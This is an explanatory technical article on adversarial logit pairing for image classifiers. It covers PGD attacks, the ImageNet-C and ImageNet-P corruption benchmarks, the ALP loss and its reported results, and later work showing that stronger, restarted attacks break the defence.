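# Adversarial logit pairing and robustness to common image perturbations

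## Two tests of a classifier: the worst small change and the average ordinary one

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is a 2018 method for training image classifiers to resist small changes that an attacker computes to cause errors. Other researchers bypassed the defence within months. However, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that a network trained with ALP gave steadier predictions under mild noise, blur and weather effects. ALP was not designed for these effects.

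Both findings concern "robustness". Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that in papers the word often means only resistance to attack. But accuracy under attack and accuracy in fog are separate quantities, and researchers measure them with separate tests.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 12,288 numbers in all, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

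$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are toucan, pelican and teapot, with logits 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

In training, the usual measure of how wrong the network is on a given image is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a toucan and 2.17 if it shows a pelican. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to lower the average loss over many labelled images. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels instead, with $\theta$ held fixed, shows which way to nudge each pixel to increase the loss.

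### How small is small, and what the attacker knows

The size of a change is usually measured with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. If three values move by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.03 and the $\ell_2$ norm is about 0.037.

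The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm. Papers often write budgets as fractions of 255 because ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, which some papers write as $\varepsilon = 8$, lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose budgets have become standard. Its $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of 32-by-32 photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ track with a budget of 0.5.

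These budgets are a crude stand-in for whether a person would see the same picture. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left leaves it looking identical, but changes the pixel values at any sharp edge by far more than eight levels.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attackers can still compute a perturbation on their own model and hope it transfers to the target. White-box attacks are less realistic, but they are the proper test of a worst case.

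Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker picked. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse is not always true.

### Searching for the worst change

Nobody can check every perturbation within a budget, so researchers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both attack and defence:

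$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $y$ the correct label. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the gradient's sign, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full step size $\alpha$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point in that set.

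For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projection is clipping. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 might start the attack at 103, a random point within the budget. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection clips to 108, where it stays. A second clip keeps every value within the legal range of an image. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. A targeted version replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label and steps downhill on the loss. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$, the procedure is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

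A successful PGD attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but PGD can also fail when a successful perturbation exists, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true adversarial robustness. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the bound was tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the attacks ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence came from ordinarily trained networks and networks trained against PGD, and did not cover other kinds of defence.

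Training against PGD means solving a problem with two nested parts. Over $N$ training images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to the image. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on that image with an allowed perturbation, holding the parameters $\theta$ fixed. The trainer then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these losses. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current network, then updates $\theta$ by training on the attacked images with their original labels.

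Such an update does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because changing $\theta$ also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem guarantees a decrease for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Training could still fail in two ways. Small networks predicted one class for every input, and networks trained against one-step FGSM at large budgets learned to resist FGSM but remained highly vulnerable to PGD.

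"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2, with a budget of 8. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.8% under a white-box attack of 20 PGD steps, 64.2% against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% against perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy. Accuracy therefore varied by about 40 points depending on what the attacker knew about the network.

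Those are 2017 figures. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget. That model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

### Three definitions

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare adversarial robustness with two other quantities. In the table, $f$ is the classifier, $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability over images and labels, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $b$ is the budget, $C$ is a collection of corruptions, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a collection of slight perturbations, with each corruption or perturbation weighted roughly by how often it occurs in the world. They call the last quantity "perturbation robustness", but "perturbation stability" is clearer because the quantity doesn't depend on whether the predictions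 are correct.

| Quantity | Definition | Which change counts | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | $\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b} \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$ | The worst one within the budget, computed for this classifier | The label is correct |
| Corruption robustness | $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)]$ | The average one, possibly severe, aimed at no classifier | The label is correct |
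| Perturbation stability | $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}[\mathbb{P}(f(e(x))=f(x))]$ | The average one, slight, aimed at no classifier | The label is unchanged |

Read literally, the formula in the adversarial row picks a single $\delta$ for the whole dataset, because the minimum is outside the probability. PGD computes a separate $\delta$ for each image, and the training objective of Mądry and colleagues accordingly has its maximum inside the average. The per-image version is a harder test for the classifier, and published accuracies under attack refer to it.

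A stability score means little without an accuracy score beside it. A classifier that labels every image "teapot" has perfect perturbation stability but is useless.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

To estimate corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
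- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 corruptions. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so that each foggy image, for example, has a different fog pattern. Researchers are asked not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are provided for tuning a method.

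Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides by the errors of a fixed baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})}$$

AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of fog-corrupted images, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a standard network of the next generation, misclassifies about 54.1%, so its corruption error for fog is 54.1 / 81.9, or 66%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over all 15 corruption types and is 76.7% for ResNet-50. This means that ResNet-50 makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets three quarters of corrupted images wrong.

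A network can also lower its mCE by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. The relative corruption error corrects for this by first subtracting each network's error on clean images, which is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. For fog, ResNet-50's relative score is (54.1 − 23.9) / (81.9 − 43.5), or about 79%. Over all 15 types its relative score is 105%, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, though it is much more accurate on clean images.

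Two smaller versions, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, require less compute. The first applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images, and the second to 64-by-64 images in 200 classes. Papers do not always score results on these datasets relative to AlexNet. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports plain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C averaged over the five severities, so higher is better. In its experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 correctly classifies 95.1% of clean images and 74.6% of corrupted ones.

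Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that today's large models train on images scraped from the web, where blur, noise and compression are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the test corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones. As a replacement, they built six deliberately artificial distortions. One large model with 99.8% accuracy on their clean images scored only 24.6% when they pasted unrelated image patches over the picture. Scores on ImageNet-C are still improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a seven-billion-parameter model, against 24.1 for its predecessor, where lower is better. The results table does not name the metric, so 19.6 may not be comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7. Familiarity is much less of a concern for the 2019 results, since those networks had trained only on clean ImageNet images.

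### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

ImageNet-P measures perturbation stability. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In a translation sequence, the picture slides sideways one pixel per frame. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet have matching versions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ALP on the Tiny ImageNet version, Tiny ImageNet-P.

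The score counts how often the prediction changes. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and let $F_i$ be the number of times the prediction changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$. The flip probability of classifier $f$ for perturbation $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

where the denominator is the number of neighbouring pairs of frames. Noise sequences follow a different rule. Their frames do not build on one another, so the comparison is always with the clean first frame.

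If a classifier labels the five frames of a sequence toucan, pelican, pelican, pelican, toucan, its prediction changes between neighbouring frames in two of four comparisons, so the flip probability is 50%. For a noise sequence, the comparison is with the first frame instead. Three of the four later frames differ from it, so the flip probability would be 75%.

A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations. On scale sequences, ResNet-18's prediction changes between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet's 23.53%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%. The mean top-5 distance (mT5D) measures changes in the ranking of the five most likely classes, also relative to AlexNet. Before the division by AlexNet's distance, a swap of the first and second guesses adds 2 points and a swap of the fifth and sixth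 adds 1.

A change to a network can improve its corruption robustness but make it less stable. Batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling a network's internal signals, improved the mCE of the network VGG-19 from 88.9% to 81.6% but worsened its mT5D from 78.6% to 80.5%.

### Length and direction

The sizes involved in the two kinds of test are not what one might guess. Take a 64-by-64 colour image with its 12,288 values between 0 and 1, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value. In so many dimensions the length of such noise hardly varies: as Kireev and colleagues note, it concentrates around the standard deviation times the square root of the number of values. Here that is 0.1 × 110.85, an $\ell_2$ length of about 11.1. (Clipping to the legal range shortens it a little.)

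An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, can make a change with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 16/255 × 110.85, or about 7.0, by moving every value the full 16/255. The random noise is more than 50% longer, and over half of its individual values exceed 16/255 in magnitude.

Unlike the noise, an attack has a chosen direction. The simplest case is a linear score, $w^\top x$, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that the worst change under an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves every value by the full amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all the small effects add. If every weight has size 0.01, the attacker shifts the score by 16/255 × 0.01 × 12,288, or about 7.7. With the random noise, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift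 is about 0.11.

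## How adversarial logit pairing trains a classifier, and what its authors reported

By early 2018, adversarial training against PGD had held up under close scrutiny on small datasets, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it on ImageNet and found that it helped only a little. They then added one term to the loss, and the accuracy they measured under attack rose about sevenfold.

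### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of $m$ labelled images. As in ordinary adversarial training, the trainer first runs PGD on each image $x_i$ to get an attacked copy $\tilde{x}_i$. Both versions then pass through the network, giving clean logits $z_i$ and attacked logits $\tilde{z}_i$. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert z_i - \tilde{z}_i\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

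The first two parts of the loss are the cross-entropy on the clean image and on the attacked image. The third, the pairing term, is the sum of squared differences between the two images' logits, weighted by $\lambda$.

Without the pairing term, the method is what Kannan and colleagues call mixed-minibatch PGD (M-PGD), their baseline. Mądry and colleagues had trained only on attacked images. M-PGD also includes clean images in the loss, which helped preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures.

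Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. Clean logits of (4, 1, 0) give class 1 a probability of 0.94 and a cross-entropy of about 0.07. The attack moves the logits to (2, 3, 0), so the network predicts class 2. The probability of class 1 drops to 0.26 and the cross-entropy rises to about 1.35. The logits differ by 2, −2 and 0, so the squared difference is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pairing term is 0.5 × 8 = 4. The loss for this image is 0.07 + 1.35 + 4 = 5.42, and the pairing term makes up almost three quarters of it.

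### What the pairing term penalises

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. The pairing term depends on every logit, but ignores which class is correct.

| Clean logits | Attacked logits | Cross-entropies | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | 0.07 and 1.35 | 8 |
| (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 1) | 0.07 and 0.07 | 2 |
| (4, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | 0.07 and 0.07 | 3 |
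| (8, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 0) | 0.00 and 0.02 | 9 |
| (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 2.17 and 2.17 | 0 |

An attack that swaps the scores of two wrong classes changes the pairing term but not cross-entropy. Adding 1 to every logit does the same, because the probabilities stay identical. A drop from (8, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 0) barely affects cross-entropy, since the network is still confident and correct, but it raises the pairing term more than the successful attack at the top of the table does. If the network gives both images the same wrong logits, the pairing term is zero, so the loss still needs cross-entropy.

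Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, examined how the pairing term changes the training updates. A typical attack lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. Cross-entropy on the attacked image already pushes those logits back, and the pairing term pushes them the same way. On the clean image, however, the pairing term works against cross-entropy and makes the network less confident. In the worked example, cross-entropy pushes the clean logit of class 1 up with a gradient of 0.06, while the pairing term, at $\lambda = 0.5$, pushes it down with a gradient of 2.

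### Why pairing might help

In adversarial training, the network learns to label a picture of a cat "cat" even when the picture has been altered to make the network mistake it for a dog. Nothing in the loss indicates that the altered picture is more similar to the original than to a picture of any other cat. Logit pairing adds this information. Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that it would lead the network to compute its logits from meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore the spurious directions that attacks exploit. They also compared pairing to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. In pairing, the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images serve as targets for each other.

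This is a reasonable story, but the pairing term has a cheaper way to fall. Summers and Dinneen expand it:

$$\lVert z - \tilde{z}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert z\rVert_2^2 - 2\,z^\top\tilde{z} + \lVert\tilde{z}\rVert_2^2$$

In the example, the penalty is 17 − 22 + 13 = 8. Only the middle term rewards agreement between the two images; the other two penalise large logits. If the network halves all its logits, the penalty drops from 8 to 2 even though the attack still succeeds.

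In experiments on CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the clean logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding a penalty on the size of the logits to ordinary adversarial training, with no pairing, recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement against a 10-step PGD attack. Adding the same penalty to ALP made the results worse. ALP's whole improvement was only three or four percentage points, so "half" is a rough figure, but the result suggests that not all of ALP's benefit comes from a better understanding of the images.

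More recent work has tried to make the logits agree without shrinking them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, argue that clean and attacked images follow different distributions, so forcing their logits to match in absolute size is too strict and lowers clean accuracy. They divide each logit vector by its length before comparing. The squared difference between (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) becomes 0.52, and halving all the logits doesn't change it. They also multiply the penalty by one minus the clean probability of the correct class, so that it falls mainly on images the network is unsure about. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.1% for ALP. However, the training also averaged the network's parameters across epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of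 the new penalty.

### Pairing and squeezing without an attack

To separate the effect of pairing from the effect of the attacked images, Kannan and colleagues also paired clean images with each other. Clean logit pairing splits a batch into two halves and penalises the difference between the logits of image $i$ and image $i + m/2$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\lVert z_i - z_{i+m/2}\rVert_2^2$$

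Clean pairing uses random pairs, so the network might be trained to give a toucan and a teapot similar logits. This has nothing to do with keeping an image's meaning fixed under attack, and the authors meant the method as a control. To their surprise, it gave high accuracy under PGD on two small datasets. They suspected that the network was just learning smaller logits, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. It did slightly better than clean pairing on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Neither method computes an attack during training, so both need about as much computation as ordinary training.

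Both rely on Gaussian augmentation, that is, random noise added to the training images. On MNIST, noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly 0 to about 25%. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, studied the combination with a simple approximation. If logits respond linearly to pixels, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that turns the correct class $y$ into class $k$ is

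$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. With a lead of 3 and a denominator of 100, the attacker needs a change of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Halving every logit halves both quantities, so small logits alone don't protect the classifier. To protect it, the gradients have to shrink by a larger factor than the lead does.

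Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect, and that squeezing has it only with noise. They trained two MNIST networks with the same squeezing strength. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the one trained without noise scored 0% and the one trained with noise scored 76%. They argue that the penalty flattens the network's response only at the training images, and that noise extends the flat region to the images around them. This may not protect against a more thorough search. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already cut the accuracy of their own clean-pairing and squeezing networks on MNIST to 5% or less.

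### Virtual adversarial training, label smoothing and mixup

The earlier method most similar to ALP is virtual adversarial training (VAT). Miyato, Maeda and colleagues designed it, in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), for learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. VAT looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, because finding the one that most increases cross-entropy would require a label. It then penalises that change in the probabilities. VAT aims to reduce errors on ordinary test images, and it takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

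VAT usually measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/\tilde{p}_j)$, where $p$ and $\tilde{p}$ are the probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 1.06, or 1.61 if the two images are swapped, whereas ALP's squared difference is 8 in either order. Adding 1 to every logit of the attacked image changes ALP's pairing term but not the KL divergence.

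On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that VAT improved on PGD training but that ALP beat VAT at several settings, with the KL divergence taken in either direction. They guessed that the gradients of the KL divergence can become very small, or that tying both sets of logits to the same average may help training. Cui, Zhu and colleagues later proved, in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025), that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a weighted squared error on the gaps between logits, which acts on the clean prediction. The other is a cross-entropy that acts on the perturbed prediction and uses the clean prediction as its label. VAT holds the clean prediction fixed during the update, so the squared-error part drops out and only the perturbed prediction moves towards the clean one, while ALP moves both towards each other.

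Label smoothing and mixup change the training labels. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with, say, 90%, and divides the rest among the other classes. This discourages overconfidence but does not limit the logits themselves, since logits of (103, 101, 100) give the same probabilities as (3, 1, 0). Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Kannan and colleagues compared both methods with ALP on ImageNet, using a ResNet-101 network. Accuracy under white-box PGD was 0.1% with mixup, 1.6% with label smoothing and 30.2% with ALP.

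However, a 10-step attack can make such methods look more robust than they are. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen found that a network trained with label smoothing alone scored 41.7% against 10 PGD steps but only 7.2% against 1,000.

### The reported accuracies

The main experiments used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. All the attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Kannan and colleagues reported.

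| Dataset | Training | White-box | Black-box | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | M-PGD | 93.2 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | ALP | 96.4 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | M-PGD | 44.4 | 55.4 | 96.9 |
| SVHN | ALP | 46.9 | 56.2 | 96.2 |
| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1 | 55.8 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | M-PGD | 3.9 | 36.5 | not given |
| ImageNet | ALP | 27.9 | 46.7 | 72 |

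The attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps of 3/255 within a budget of 12/255 on SVHN. The exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little. Values from about 0.2 to 1 worked on MNIST, as did most values from 0.5 to 1 on SVHN, where values above 2 brought no benefit.

The ImageNet experiment tested InceptionV3 against eight attacks and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. The largest perturbation budget was 16/255, and attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. Pairing raised white-box accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%, and the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five highest scores from 10.3% to 55.4%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 1.5% to 27.9%, but 1.5% was the best result of earlier defences, so the 3.9% baseline is a better measure of what pairing added.

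The gain of 24 points is eight to ten times the gains on MNIST and SVHN, and the explanation about meaningful features does not obviously account for the difference. The test was also fairly easy in two ways. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, so an attack that starts at one edge of the budget cannot reach the other edge, 32/255 away. All the attacks were also targeted, in both training and testing. Kannan and colleagues chose this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the classifier confuse one breed of dog with a very similar one, which reveals little about security. That is a fair reason for an attacker to prefer targeted attacks, but they are easier to defend against than untargeted ones.

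The black-box results were less dramatic. The best existing defence was ensemble adversarial training, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on perturbations computed for other networks. Its reported black-box accuracy on ImageNet was 66.6%. Perturbations computed on an ALP network reduced this to 47.1%, about level with ALP's own 46.7%. (The paper's text also gives 47.1% for ALP, but its table gives 46.7%.) Kannan and colleagues suspected that the attack transferred so well because they had trained the ALP network against multi-step attacks. With ALP, ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 30.2% under white-box attack, which was better than InceptionV3, but 36.0% under black-box attack, which was much worse.

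### Computing cost and stated limits

The attack accounts for almost all of ALP's computation. Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training against $k$ steps takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training. The pairing term itself adds very little, because the network computes both sets of logits anyway. For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used 53 machines with one Nvidia P100 graphics card each. Three were spares, and the other 50 processed 32 images each, for a batch of 1,600. Training took about six days.

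They described the drop in clean accuracy to 72% as slight and well worth the gain in accuracy under attack. They cautioned that they had measured this gain only against attacks they had tried, and had no proof that a better attack would not lower accuracy further. Methods that could prove this did not scale to networks of this size. They regarded defending against attacks within a norm budget as a simplified task suited to benchmarks, and expected real attackers to use other kinds of change. They wrote that their defences were not yet sufficient to secure a real system and that someone might develop attacks against them. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cut the accuracy of a released ImageNet model to 0.6% at the same budget.

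## How the defence was bypassed, and what was left of it

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained networks for ALP in July 2018, according to *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the code page of Mosbach and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues published their attack on one of those networks the same month. They used ordinary PGD but ran it for longer.

### More steps of the same attack

The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, within the original budget of 16/255.

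The targeted attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. The network gave that class for 98.6% of the images and the correct class for 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also scored roughly 0% at this perturbation budget, so the defence gave almost no protection against an attacker who ran more steps.

The attacked network was a ResNet-v2-50 for ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, according to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the page for the attack code. The published ImageNet accuracies were for an InceptionV3 and a ResNet-101. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result of the attack but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan's group was still investigating those models.

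Kannan and colleagues do not appear to have published the outcome, or revised or withdrawn the paper. The March 2018 preprint still gives 27.9%. It is unclear whether a conference ever published it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists it as a paper at NIPS, a machine learning conference, but the March 2019 version of Mosbach and colleagues' paper cites only the preprint.

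### Why slow convergence looked like robustness

To understand why short attacks had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. They moved away from each image in two directions. One, $r_1$, was the sign of the gradient, which is the direction of a PGD step. The other, $r_2$, moved each pixel value up or down at random. The height of the plot at distances $a$ and $b$ along these directions is

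$$L(\theta,\; x + a\,r_1 + b\,r_2,\; y)$$

Around some images, the ALP network had a lower loss close to the image than an ordinary network did, and a "bumpier" surface.

Bumps in the loss surface can mislead PGD because each step relies only on the gradient at the current point. Suppose a pixel value has to rise by 16 levels before the network misclassifies the image, and each step moves it by 2. If the gradient always points up, 8 steps are enough. If it points the wrong way in 3 of every 10 steps, the value rises only 8 levels per 10 steps and needs about 20 steps. A 10-step test would then count the image as correctly classified, even though a perturbation within the budget fools the network.

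Engstrom and colleagues also recorded the loss after every step of an attack. On the image they plotted, PGD succeeded against both networks but needed more steps against the ALP network. They found the same pattern across their data. ALP had made the perturbations take more steps to find, but it did not remove them, which is a case of gradient masking.

The loss plots are weaker evidence than the attack itself. They cover only two directions out of 12,288, and an odd-looking surface does not prove that a network is vulnerable. Mosbach and colleagues used the pairing penalty to train an MNIST network. Its loss had a local maximum at the original image, so small steps in any plotted direction lowered the loss. Such a surface should hinder a gradient attack, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack they could devise.

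### Stronger attacks on three datasets

Mosbach and colleagues tested a much wider range of models in October 2018. Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, with Gaussian augmentation. They also trained networks with ALP and with adversarial training alone, then attacked each network on 1,000 test images. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks were targeted on Tiny ImageNet and untargeted on the other two datasets.

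They first searched for the most damaging combination of step size and number of steps, then restarted PGD from many random points and kept the most harmful result for each image. The strongest attack on MNIST took 200 steps of size 50/255 from 10,000 starting points. On the other datasets it took 400 steps of size 4/255 from 100 starting points. The table gives percentage accuracy under a default PGD attack with one start and then under the strongest attack.

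| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.4 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 → 4.1 | 2.8 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 1.7 | 12.8 → 0.8 |
| Clean images, with pairing penalty | 96.0 → 88.9 | 23.6 → 10.7 | 17.2 → 0.8 |
| Clean and attacked images | 95.6 → 88.2 | 18.6 → 7.3 | 25.1 → 9.4 |
| Clean and attacked images, with pairing penalty | 97.2 → 89.9 | 21.8 → 10.5 | 26.3 → 13.5 |
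| Attacked images only | 95.2 → 88.0 | 16.0 → 6.7 | 25.5 → 16.3 |
| Attacked images only, with pairing penalty | 96.6 → 85.7 | 19.0 → 6.4 | 25.4 → 16.5 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave no real robustness on any dataset. On MNIST, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, and to 5.0% with the restarts. Changing the type of attack reduced accuracy less. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly shifted copies of the image, left accuracy at 54.1% from a single start.

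Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses that PGD reached on a single image from 10,000 starting points, which shows the effect of restarts. They marked a loss of $-\ln(0.1)$, or about 2.3. Above this value, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability. For some images, only a few starting points led to such a loss. If one start in 1,000 works, a single attempt fails 99.9% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

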